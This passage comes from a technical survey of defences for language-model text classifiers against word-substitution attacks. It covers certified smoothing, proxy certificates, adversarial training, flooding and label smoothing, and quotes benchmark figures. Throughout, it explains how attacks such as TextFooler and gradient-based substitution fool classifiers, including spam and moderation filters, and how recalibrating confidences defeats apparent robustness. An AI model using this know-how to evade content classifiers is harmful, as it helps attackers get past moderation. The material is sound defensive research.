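| RanMASK | 86.9% | 2.33 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| CERT-ED | 88.3% | 2.35 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.86 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
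| AdaptDel+ | 88.1% | 2.77 | 1.8 | 2.8, plus 12 for the search |

AdaptDel took about half as long to train as the undefended model, since it trains on shortened texts. The extra computation comes at prediction. The timings are for one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Certifying a million film reviews a day would take about 154 of these cards with RanMASK, 34 with AdaptDel and 21 with AdaptDel+. Without a defence, one card could label them in about 45 minutes, assuming that a plain forward pass takes as long as processing one of RanMASK's masked copies. AdaptDel's speed advantage over CERT-ED did not hold on spam e-mails, where AdaptDel took 4.1 seconds per text and CERT-ED took 3.3.

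How much a certificate covers depends strongly on the task. Spam is easy to recognise from a handful of words, so AdaptDel+ could delete most of each e-mail and still classify 96.9% of e-mails correctly, compared with 98.0% for the undefended model. Its average certified radius was 12.35 words, in e-mails averaging 228 words. Guessing the star rating of a Yelp review from a few words is much harder. The undefended model scored 69.3% on this task, while every smoothed model scored below 59% and had an average certified radius of less than one word.

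Varying AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate on IMDB produced much the same trade-off as in the worked example. Deleting at least half the words gave a clean accuracy of 94.6% and an average radius of 0.34. Raising the minimum to 95% increased the radius to 4.26 and reduced clean accuracy to 85.3%.

AdaptDel had larger proven radii than CERT-ED but did no better under actual attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, with 100 copies per query to limit computation, AdaptDel classified 48.5% correctly under TextFooler and CERT-ED 53.0%. With so few reviews, the difference may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues point out that they tuned the deletion rate for the worst case in the proof, which does not necessarily help against a particular attack program.

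A service doesn't have to certify every text it labels. It must still hold a vote for each text, because the certificate applies to the result of the vote, but 50 or 100 copies may be enough to find a clear winner. It can reserve the thousands of extra copies for occasional audits, or for texts where a mistake would be serious.

### Certificates for a large language model

When the classifier is a large language model, every copy requires another compute-intensive call. Such a model also handles masked text poorly because it wasn't trained on texts with most of the words missing. SelfDenoise, a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, has the language model fill in the missing words before it classifies each copy, which adds more calls.

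CluCERT replaces that step with a dictionary. It first asks the language model to rank the words of the text by importance and keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The language model classifies the copies in that group, and their labels are counted as votes. Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is several generations old. For 1,000 copies of one text, it was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. The average certified radius on AG News was 3.51 words, compared with 3.08 for SelfDenoise and 2.78 for RanMASK. On SST-2 the three radii were 1.58, 1.38 and 1.24. The speed-up comes from making the copies faster, and the model still has to classify most of them.

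CluCERT's certified radii are better read as estimates than as proofs. They cover the shortened text, but an attacker who edits the original may also change which words the model considers important, so a single edit could alter several words of the shortened version. The proof also assumes that two texts give identical copies whenever the altered words are among those replaced. This holds for a mask symbol, which looks the same whatever it hides, but generally not for synonyms, because the program looks up synonyms of the word it is replacing, and the attacker chose that word. Discarding the smaller groups of copies raises the same difficulty, since an altered text may produce different groups. CluCERT may well be a good practical defence. Against TextBugger, it had lower attack success rates than RanMASK and SelfDenoise, for example 29.8% on AG News compared with 47.1% and 34.4%.

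### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, runs the full proof on only a few hundred ordinary inputs before deployment and uses the results to set a threshold. When a new input arrives, ProxC makes one random copy and approves the input if the classifier's confidence on that copy is above the threshold. On average, ProxC wrongly approves at most 5% of all inputs, where a wrong approval means that an attack has changed the input's label.

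The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and small changes to the pixels. The full proof took 2,000 passes per image, 50 to find the label and 1,950 to certify it. ProxC took 51, the same 50 for the label and one for the approval. It approved 56.1% of the images, compared with 70.1% for the full proof. In a second mode, the program runs the full proof whenever the proxy rejects an image. This mode took 829 passes on average and approved 72.4% of the images, slightly more than the full proof because some approvals are false. The fallback mode saves fewer passes as the certificate has to cover larger changes. At the largest radius for which the fallback worked, the proxy rejected three images in four, and the average was 1,512 passes.

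The guarantee holds on average across inputs, not for each input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the full proof did not support about 6% of the proxy's approvals overall, but 12% of those for cats and deer. The average also assumes that attackers choose only the changes to the inputs, not the inputs themselves. That assumption is doubtful in content moderation, because a spammer writes the whole message and can stick to the kinds of text on which the proxy does badly.

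Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried ProxC on AG News, with CERT-ED as the full proof. This experiment concerns inserted tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than synonyms. The last column is the false-approval rate divided by the share of texts approved.

| Inserted tokens | Certified by the full proof | Approved by ProxC | Approvals without support from the full proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
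| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 73% |

False approvals stay below 5% of all texts throughout, as promised. But at five insertions the proxy approves so few texts that nearly three quarters of its approvals are texts the full proof could not certify. Some of these may still be safe, since the full proof also misses safe texts, but an operator who takes "approved" to mean "probably safe" would be misled.

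Substitutions are harder still for this method. To allow for one inserted token, the program multiplies its 5% target by the deletion rate, so 90% deletion lowers the calibration target to 4.5%. To allow for one substitution, it has to subtract the share of tokens kept, which at 90% deletion gives a target below zero (5% − 10%). The single-copy version could cover a synonym swap only if the program deleted more than 95% of the text. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that they could effectively certify only insertions.

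### Objections to certificates

Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences depend on knowing the attacker's synonym set, when attackers can use any word. This is a serious problem for interval bounds and SAFER. The synonym sets that Jia and colleagues used are far smaller than TextFooler's, and BERT-Attack uses no fixed list. The objection also applies to growth bounds, since Bouri and Saoud themselves define robustness over a synonym set, with up to eight neighbours per word.

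This objection does not apply to masking and deletion, because their proofs allow any replacement word. Their weakness is that they cover only a few changed words. An average radius of 2.3 to 2.9 words is about 1% of an IMDB review, well below the 10% that the 2021 benchmark allowed. On short news items the proofs cover a larger share of the text, five words out of 44, or 11%, which is more than a third of the benchmark's limit for news. Much of the guarantee, however, covers replacements that no reader would accept as synonyms and that a word-substitution attacker would never make.

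Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that a certificate does not show whether the input was clean or already attacked. If an attacker has already pushed a text well across the boundary between two labels, the wrong label may be stable there and so be certified. They also warn that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more than the mathematics provides.

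The first point is correct, but the certificate is still useful. If a text has a certificate for five substitutions and the attacker changed five words or fewer, the original lies within the certified range, so the model would have given it the same label. If a certified label is wrong, then either the model would also have mislabelled the original or the attacker changed more than five words. Changing more words takes more effort and makes the text read more oddly, which gives human readers and detectors a better chance of spotting the attack. An operator can also send uncertified texts to a moderator, though with the IMDB radii above there would be a great many of them.

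The warning about expectations is harder to answer, because certificates from smoothing can be wrong by chance. The AdaptDel and CluCERT experiments both allowed an error probability of 5% per text. For a million texts a day, that allows up to 50,000 false certificates daily, though the actual number would probably be much lower because most votes are not close. A stricter standard adds fairly little computation compared with the rest. In the worked example, certifying six substitutions takes 67 unanimous copies at an error probability of 5% and 155 at 0.1%.

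## Experiments on training with adversarial examples

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a classifier's prediction for any particular text will withstand word substitutions, but nearly all its extra computation happens before deployment. One main form, adversarial data augmentation, trains the model on texts that an attack has altered, keeping each text's original label. The other trains it on shifted embeddings, which takes much less computation, but those embeddings don't correspond to actual words.

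### Attacked texts as training data

Producing an altered text takes far more computation than training on it. According to Yoo and Qi, producing one can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes, depending on the search algorithm, while training on it takes three. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, Xu also identifies slow attacks as the limit on adversarial training.

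A smarter search helps only a little if the attack program can access just the model's outputs. Belde and colleagues first delete whole sentences to find the most influential one, then look for the most influential words inside it. On IMDB, this cut the average number of queries from 425 to 362 against DistilBERT. Against Llama 3, it took 436 queries at best, compared with 430 for the plain search.

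In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how many altered texts are worth making. They added between one and four different altered copies of each SST-2 training sentence, which made the training set two to five times its original size. They fine-tuned BERT on each version with the same settings and measured the average performance drop over three attacks. The drop shrank as the data grew, but the gains levelled off at around four to five times the original size. The undefended model's drop was 81.7%. The same researchers reduced it to 58.4% with a method that uses no adversarial examples, and none of the augmented models got that low.

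By a rough estimate, the later copies add too much computation for the benefit they bring. TextFooler averaged 87 queries per sentence against the undefended model. At that rate, generating four copies with TextFooler would take about 350 forward passes per original sentence, and training on all five versions for four epochs would take the equivalent of another 60. Ordinary fine-tuning for four epochs takes the equivalent of 12. The total is therefore about 34 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, and generation accounts for 85% of it. With a single copy, the total is about 9 times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

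One likely reason for the levelling off is that all the copies come from attacks on a fixed model, so they probably exploit the same few weaknesses. Once training has corrected those weaknesses, more copies help little. Attacking the model again as it trains would avoid this, but that is practical only with a much faster attack.

### Faster attacks on text

Yoo and Qi designed the attack A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", for adversarial training. The model trains for one ordinary epoch and then three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program attacks training texts in random order until the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set. A2T resembles TextFooler but needs less computation. It ranks words by gradient instead of deleting them one by one, and it looks up synonyms in a precomputed list. It also replaces TextFooler's large sentence-comparison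 model with a version of DistilBERT that needs a tenth of the memory. The gradient ranking alone halved the time needed to attack 1,000 film reviews, and the smaller comparison model reduced it further, to 5,988 seconds.

Attacking one review still takes six seconds. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews and needed altered versions of 20% of them, or 4,000, for each adversarial epoch. Generating these would take 6.7 hours on the same hardware if every attack succeeded. But the attack fooled an ordinary BERT on only 42.9% of test reviews, and at that rate 4,000 successes take about 9,300 attempts, or 15.5 hours. Generation gets slower as the defence starts to work. After training, the success rate was 12.7%, at which attacking all 20,000 reviews would produce only 2,540 altered ones. Raising the target above 20% doesn't seem to help. When Yoo and Qi varied it between none and all of the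 training set, 20% gave the most robust model.

As the attack success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%. Two general-purpose augmentation methods that don't require an attack also gave some protection. Training on reviews translated into German and back lowered the success rate to 33.1%, and SSMBA lowered it to 29.5%. On the short sentences of MR, neither method made much difference, while A2T reduced the rate from 20.9% to 13.2%.

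A2T uses the gradient to choose which word to replace but still has to query the model about each synonym. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, use the gradient for both choices. If w is the embedding of the original word, ŵ that of a synonym, and g the gradient of the loss at that word, then

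estimated rise in loss = (ŵ − w) · g.

Suppose the gradient is (2, 1). A synonym that moves the embedding by (0.3, −0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and one that moves it by (0.1, 0.4) scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the program ranks the second higher. It computes this score for every synonym of every word, makes the highest-scoring substitution, and checks whether the classifier's label is still correct. If it is, the program computes a new gradient and repeats the process, changing at most a quarter of the words. Each substitution takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of synonyms, which together equal about three forward passes. Changing five words therefore takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes, while TextFooler typically needs hundreds.

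The fast gradient projection method took 29 seconds to produce 200 altered texts against an LSTM on AG News, compared with 643 seconds for a plain greedy search and 28,203 for PWWS. Across all datasets and networks, it was about 20 times as fast as the greedy search, which the paper treats as the next fastest. The exact ratio deserves some caution. PWWS took only 122 seconds against a CNN, less than half the time of the greedy search, so its long time against the LSTM is probably due more to the program than to the algorithm.

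At this speed, a defender can attack every training text with the model's current parameters. The resulting defence, ATFL, minimises

½ loss(original) + ½ loss(altered) + ½ (distance between the model's raw scores for the two).

For the LSTM on AG News, accuracy under PWWS rose from 30.0% to 88.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 92.0%. On the Yahoo questions, accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% to 68.5%. The CNN on AG News scored 77.0% under PWWS without the last term of the formula and 88.0% with it. TRADES, a related method that works very well on images, scored 33.5%, below the undefended CNN's 37.5%.

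These are some of the best results for any defence, but each comes from just 200 texts and from networks much smaller than BERT. ATFL also trains on a fixed synonym list, and at least one of the test attacks defines synonyms in the same way.

### Single-word changes

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) change only one word per training text. Many successful attacks also change only one word, including 17% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on AG News and 49% on MR.

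SP-Defense runs one forward and one backward pass on a training text. It uses the gradient to estimate how much putting each vocabulary word in each position would lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It makes the substitution with the largest estimated drop and trains on the result without checking whether the classifier mislabels it. Half of each training batch consists of texts altered this way. The other half is a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts that contain a word typical of a different label.

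Xu and colleagues first trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary batches and then on 20,000 of these mixed ones. Half the texts in the second stage need an extra forward and backward pass, so that stage takes 1.5 times as much computation as the first. The whole procedure therefore takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is very low for a method that trains on attacked text.

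| Success rate of the single-word attack on BERT | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random replacement | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

The comparison favours SP-Defense because both the attack and the training change a single word. Even so, random replacement, which needs no gradient, achieved about a third of SP-Defense's gain on AG News. The results for DistilBERT were less consistent, and on MR the attack succeeded about as often with SP-Defense (73.4%) as without a defence (73.2%).

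SP-Defense also drops the requirement that the replacement be a synonym. The program could turn "a good film" into "a dreadful film" and still label it positive, which trains the model to rely less on any single strong word. BERT's clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, and on AG News it rose. The loss was probably small because most texts contain several clues to the right label.

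### Shifted embeddings

Even the fastest text attack has to choose among real words. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead searches for a shift δ in the embeddings that increases the loss. It starts from a small random δ, and each step moves δ a fixed distance α along g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so that δ becomes δ + α g/‖g‖. If δ is then longer than ε, PGD scales it back to length ε.

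Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not robustness to attacks. It trains the model on every step of this search instead of only the last.

Two later methods modify this procedure. TAVAT stores a running shift for each word in the vocabulary and starts from that instead of random noise. It also limits the shift word by word, so some words can move further than others. InfoBERT adds two terms to the loss. The first discourages the network from retaining details of the input that don't help predict the label, and the second ties the representation of the whole text to the words whose influence is most stable.

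Researchers first used these methods to improve ordinary accuracy, so they kept ε, the limit on the size of the shift, very small, often 0.01. Li and colleagues found that this setting loses most of the potential protection. On AG News, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the accuracy of a PGD-trained model under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%, and removing the limit gave 45.2%. For FreeLB, the three figures were 30.5%, 36.1% and 45.8%. Clean accuracy stayed close to 95% throughout.

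Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, t steps of length α can move the embeddings by at most tα, so the number of steps determines both how far and how thoroughly the method searches. This is why the number of ascent steps matters so much in FreeLB++, which removes the limit. Its robustness kept increasing up to 30 steps, although its clean accuracy peaked at 5.

With 30 steps, FreeLB++ reached 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, 21 points more than FreeLB with the smallest ε. About 15 of those points came from removing the limit on the shift's size, which adds no passes. The other 6 required 30 forward–backward pairs per text. A defender with little computing power should therefore enlarge the shift before adding steps. Neither change helped FreeLB against BERT-Attack. Its accuracy was 43.6% with the smallest ε, 42.5% with no limit and 41.8% with 30 steps. PGD's accuracy against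 BERT-Attack did improve, from 31.5% to 45.3%.

In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) compute each perturbation with one gradient step instead of several and use the saved computation to train for more epochs. Ten-step PGD took them about two hours per epoch for BERT on IMDB, on a single TITAN RTX graphics card. The extra steps changed the perturbation's direction little, as single-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of coordinates.

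The FAT method also starts each search in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch. This adds no passes, but the program has to store the signs of every shift. For IMDB's 25,000 reviews, at an average of 268 words and BERT's 768 numbers per word, this is about 5 billion signs, or 0.6 gigabytes if each takes one bit.

The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The second column is the number of epochs times the number of forward–backward pairs per epoch, with five ascent steps for PGD.

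| Training of BERT | Pairs per text | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 10 | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 60 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 20 | 37.8% | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 60 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

After ten epochs, FAT did roughly as well as PGD or better, using a third as many passes. Tripling the epochs then helped far more than PGD's four additional steps. Clean accuracy stops improving after a few epochs while robustness keeps rising, so an engineer who watches only clean accuracy will stop training too early.

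PGD's low scores in other experiments, where it was trained for ten epochs, are mostly due to insufficient training. When Yang and colleagues trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB too, it came close to FAT and slightly outperformed the version of FAT with random starting points, though it took three times as long to train.

### Blends of synonyms

An unrestricted shift can move an embedding to a place where no word lies. Two region-based methods, DNE and ASCC, confine the search to the space between a word and its synonyms. If the synonyms (including the word itself) have embeddings v₁ to v_T, the allowed points are the weighted averages

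w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

Suppose "good", "great" and "fine" have first coordinates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A blend with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a first coordinate of 0.45, close to "great". The set of all such blends, called the convex hull, is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all the synonyms. The boxes used for interval bounds contain the convex hull, but they also include corners that are not blends of the synonyms.

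DNE draws its starting weights at random and then adjusts them to raise the loss. At prediction, it averages over altered versions that are random blends of the same kind.

ASCC, which Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced, searches only during training. For each text, the program

1. takes ten gradient steps on the weights to make the model's answer for the blend differ as much as possible from its answer for the original;
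2. penalises even mixtures along the way, so that each blend ends up near a real synonym;
3. updates the model to label the original correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for the blend.

The penalty in the second step raised a CNN's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% at the standard setting. By the same count as for PGD, ten steps and an update take 11 forward–backward pairs, but the networks were small, so training on IMDB took only about 1.5 hours for the CNN and 2 hours for an LSTM on one GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

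The LSTM's accuracy under PWWS rose from 0.2% to 77.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. BERT's accuracy rose from 16.4% to 70.2% under a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. But its clean accuracy fell much more than the LSTM's, from 92.2% to 77.5%, so it mislabelled nearly three times as many unaltered reviews as before. Few platforms would accept that many errors unless most of their traffic came from attackers.

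ASCC can save computation in an unusual way, because it trains the embeddings along with the rest of the network and other models can reuse them. Dong and colleagues froze these embeddings and trained an LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.1% compared with 88.5%. One adversarial training run could therefore protect several small classifiers that each need only ordinary training.

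### Larger models

Adversarial training on altered texts requires a lot of computation for a large language model. A plain search against Llama 3 needs 430 queries per review, so making one altered copy of each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take 10.75 million forward passes. An ordinary epoch takes the equivalent of 75,000 forward passes. Shifting embeddings is far less demanding, but Yang and colleagues still left large language models out of their experiments because of the computation required.

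Low-rank fine-tuning may let adversarial training fit on a smaller machine, but it doesn't reduce the defence's computation relative to ordinary training. It freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, which saves a lot of memory and removes most of the work of computing parameter gradients. An ordinary training step then takes the equivalent of about two forward passes instead of three. An ascent step still requires a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass to the embeddings, which together also take the equivalent of about two forward passes. Five-step PGD with low-rank fine-tuning therefore needs about 12 forward passes per text, compared with 2 without the defence, so the multiplier is still 6. A single-step method like FAT would need 4, for a multiplier of 2.

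### Attacks not used in training

A model trained on one attack should resist that attack, but a deployed classifier will face others. Yoo and Qi tested their A2T-trained BERT against four attacks, including BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model as BERT-Attack does, and particle swarm optimisation (PSO). The table gives attack success rates before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
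| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

On IMDB, the protection carried over to every other attack, though it was usually weaker. On MR, it hardly carried over except to PSO, and on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the defended model than against the undefended one. A2T's attack has stricter similarity rules than the others, as its low success rates show, so the model never trained on the less similar substitutions that they make.

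Testing a model on texts made to fool another model can hide this weakness. Yoo and Qi also collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that fooled an ordinary BERT after TextFooler altered them. The A2T-trained model labelled 94.0% of them correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on that model succeeded 66.0% of the time. The 94.0% score therefore applies to an attacker who reuses old texts, not to one who can query the current model. The same is true of ATFL's scores of 88% to 92% on texts made to fool other networks, which Wang, Yang and colleagues report as evidence of resistance to transferred attacks.

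SP-Defense generalized fairly well from single-word attacks to multi-word attacks. Xu and colleagues ran three multi-word attacks against two models on four datasets, and the attack success rate fell in 20 of the 24 combinations.

DNE and ASCC are much less effective when the attacker uses different synonyms from those used in training. In tests by Li and colleagues on AG News, DNE scored 44.9% under TextFooler when it trained on the attacker's own synonym sets and 28.7% when it trained on different ones. ASCC dropped from 39.0% to 28.2%. An undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so both methods lost more than half of their benefit, even though the two synonym collections overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's collection also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's lists contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Dong and colleagues report high scores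 for ASCC, but in their tests the attack and defence shared the same synonyms.

Methods such as FAT that shift embeddings in any direction do not depend on the accuracy of a synonym list. FAT improved BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger on all four datasets Yang and colleagues tested, although these attacks find replacements in quite different ways. It was less effective against GBDA, an attack that uses the model's own gradients. Under GBDA, FAT raised accuracy from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB and from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News, but the FAT-trained model reached 70.8% and 62.3% under TextFooler. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model can therefore do much more damage than the usual tests indicate. Rephrasing is even harder to defend against. Under MAYA, which rewrites sentences as well as replacing words, the FAT-trained model classified 8.8% of IMDB reviews correctly,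 compared with 4.3% for the undefended model.

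## Experiments on training methods that generate no adversarial examples

Even single-step adversarial training doubles the passes per text. Several methods instead use the one forward and one backward pass of ordinary fine-tuning and change only the loss or how the network combines its word vectors. In most timings, they take 1.0 to 1.3 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. Their published robustness scores vary far more, and some are probably wrong.

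### A floor under the training loss

Fine-tuning can push the loss on the training texts almost to zero, at which point the model has largely memorised them. Flooding, a 2020 method for reducing this kind of overfitting, sets a floor b, called the flood level. If J is the ordinary loss on a batch of texts, training minimises

|J − b| + b.

With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3 and training proceeds as usual. A loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so the next update raises J. Once J reaches the floor, updates alternate between lowering and raising it.

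Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, argue that this alternation also protects against attacks. A step down followed by a step up, both with learning rate ε, almost cancels out and leaves

net change in parameters ≈ −(ε²/2) × gradient of ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The pair of steps therefore shrinks g and moves the model to a flat region, where small changes to its parameters hardly alter the loss. The derivation treats both steps as if they used the same batch, which they don't. Flatness in the parameters also doesn't guarantee resistance to changed words, so the case for flooding rests on experiments.

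The results depend heavily on b. Trying ten values takes ten training runs, which by Liu and colleagues' timings require about as much computation as two runs of PGD. Flooding-X narrows the search with a measure called gradient accordance, which compares the gradients of different batches. While the gradients point in similar directions, an update on one batch also lowers the loss on the others. Once they point in opposite directions, the model has begun to fit some batches at the expense of the rest, and Flooding-X sets b to the training loss at about that point.

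An epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds with flooding, 260 with ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 with PGD. Flooding raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack on SST-2 from 10.8% to 34.9%, compared with 16.6% for PGD, and slightly raised its clean accuracy. On AG News, flooding raised accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 42.4%. If these results held generally, few defenders would have a reason to use adversarial training.

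### Two later tests of Flooding-X

Two papers from 2025 retested Flooding-X and found little or no benefit. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack, first without a defence and then with Flooding-X.

| Test | SST-2 | MRPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 10.8% → 34.9% | 6.4% → 19.9% |
| Wang and Lin | 6.6% → 11.6% | 2.3% → 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 6.3% → 4.1% | 2.3% → 5.0% |

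Wang and colleagues tested BERT on eight datasets. Under TextFooler, it did worse with Flooding-X than without it on five of them, though the difference was negligible on one of the five. Wang and Lin tested four models on four datasets, and one of those models on two more. Flooding-X helped in eight of these 18 combinations, did harm in eight and made no difference in two. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

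Wang and Lin suggest that the floor applies equally to every example and stops the model from learning fine distinctions between labels. That might explain why flooding fails in their experiments, but not why it worked for Liu and colleagues. Training length is a better candidate. Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on an SST-2 training set of 67,000 examples, and robustness began to rise steeply only at epoch seven. Wang and colleagues describe four epochs on 6,920 sentences, about a twenty-fourth as much training. Flooding does nothing until the loss reaches the floor, so a short run may end before it has had much effect. Flooding-X may have been trained for longer, though, because Wang and colleagues also state that they kept each method's original default settings.

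The amount of data can't explain the gap on MRPC, where all three teams had about 3,700 training pairs, but the flood level may. On SST-2, Wang and Lin got 11.6% and Wang and colleagues got 4.1% with the same model, the same attack and nearly the same undefended score, so the method looks unstable even under similar conditions. The original results also suggest instability. When Liu and colleagues searched for the best flood level in steps of 0.01, they reached only 26.4% on SST-2. A search this thorough should roughly match the shortcut for choosing the level, unless tiny changes in the level or chance differences between runs can shift the result by several points. A defender who wants to use Flooding-X should therefore test the finished model against attacks before relying on it.

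### Softer labels

For K labels and a strength α, label smoothing lowers the correct label's target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and raises every other label's target from 0 to α/K. Adversarial label smoothing instead gives the correct label 1 − α and the whole remainder, α, to the label that the model currently considers least likely. With four news topics and α = 0.45, the targets are

- 0.6625 for the correct topic and 0.1125 for each of the others, with standard smoothing;
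- 0.55 for the correct topic, 0.45 for the least likely one and 0 for the other two, with adversarial smoothing.

Adversarial label smoothing changes the training labels but not the texts. It is called adversarial because it moves α to the least likely label, which raises the loss more than any other way of distributing it. The program can identify that label from the forward pass it has already run, so it needs no ascent steps. With only two labels, the adversarial version is normally the same as standard smoothing at twice the strength.

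Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, tested standard and adversarial label smoothing at α = 0.45. For BERT on AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 88.3% to 77.5% with standard smoothing and to 77.7% with adversarial smoothing, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Smoothing helped BERT less against TextFooler on the other datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler succeeded 96.5% of the time both with and without adversarial smoothing. When they trained BERT on film-review sentences and tested it on restaurant reviews, standard smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 99.6% to 98.3%. Smoothing could help far more against SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients. On Yelp, standard smoothing cut SemAttack's success rate from 93.6%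 to 36.2%.

Unlike Flooding-X, adversarial smoothing remained effective in the later test. Wang and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on all eight datasets, from 6.3% to 18.1% on SST-2 but only from 2.3% to 4.1% on MRPC. It beat PGD on two of the six datasets where they tested both, and it took about a third of PGD's training time.

The regularisation strength still needs tuning. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) lists this as a general weakness of regularisation, because too strong a setting lowers clean accuracy and too weak a setting barely helps. Yang and colleagues found no further gain in robustness above a strength of 0.45. The growth-bound penalty of Bouri and Saoud also changes only the loss. Bouri and colleagues note that their extended version covers only attacks that keep the number of words fixed, which excludes deletions.

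### Confidence that hides weaknesses

TextFooler relies on changes in the model's confidence to rank words. If the confidence hardly moves, the ranking is useless, even though harmful substitutions still exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose. A classifier gives each label c a raw score l_c and converts the scores into probabilities:

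probability of label c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. If two labels have scores of 4 and 1, the confidence is 0.953. With T = 0.1, the gap between the scores grows from 3 to 30, and the confidence is within about 10⁻¹³ of 1. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing both scores by the same positive number preserves their order.

Raina and colleagues did this to DeBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, on the film-review sentences of MR. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although every text that could fool the model before could still fool it. Then, acting as the attacker, they used ordinary labelled texts to find a temperature that gave sensible confidences, ran the attack on a copy of the model with that temperature, and submitted the resulting texts to the model itself. Accuracy dropped back to 17.8%.

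Training can also unintentionally make a classifier look more robust than it is. A version of PGD that rescales its gradients during training scored 58.0% under TextFooler, but 17.7% once the attacker had recalibrated the classifier's confidences. Ordinary PGD scored 19.9%.

This matters for the best scores of any method that generates no adversarial examples. Wang and Lin's own defence, TTSO++, divides the raw scores during training by

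T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, H(p) is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. On SST-2, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training RoBERTa this way took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A fixed temperature of 10 gave BERT 41.6%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the high temperature and very little from the entropy term.

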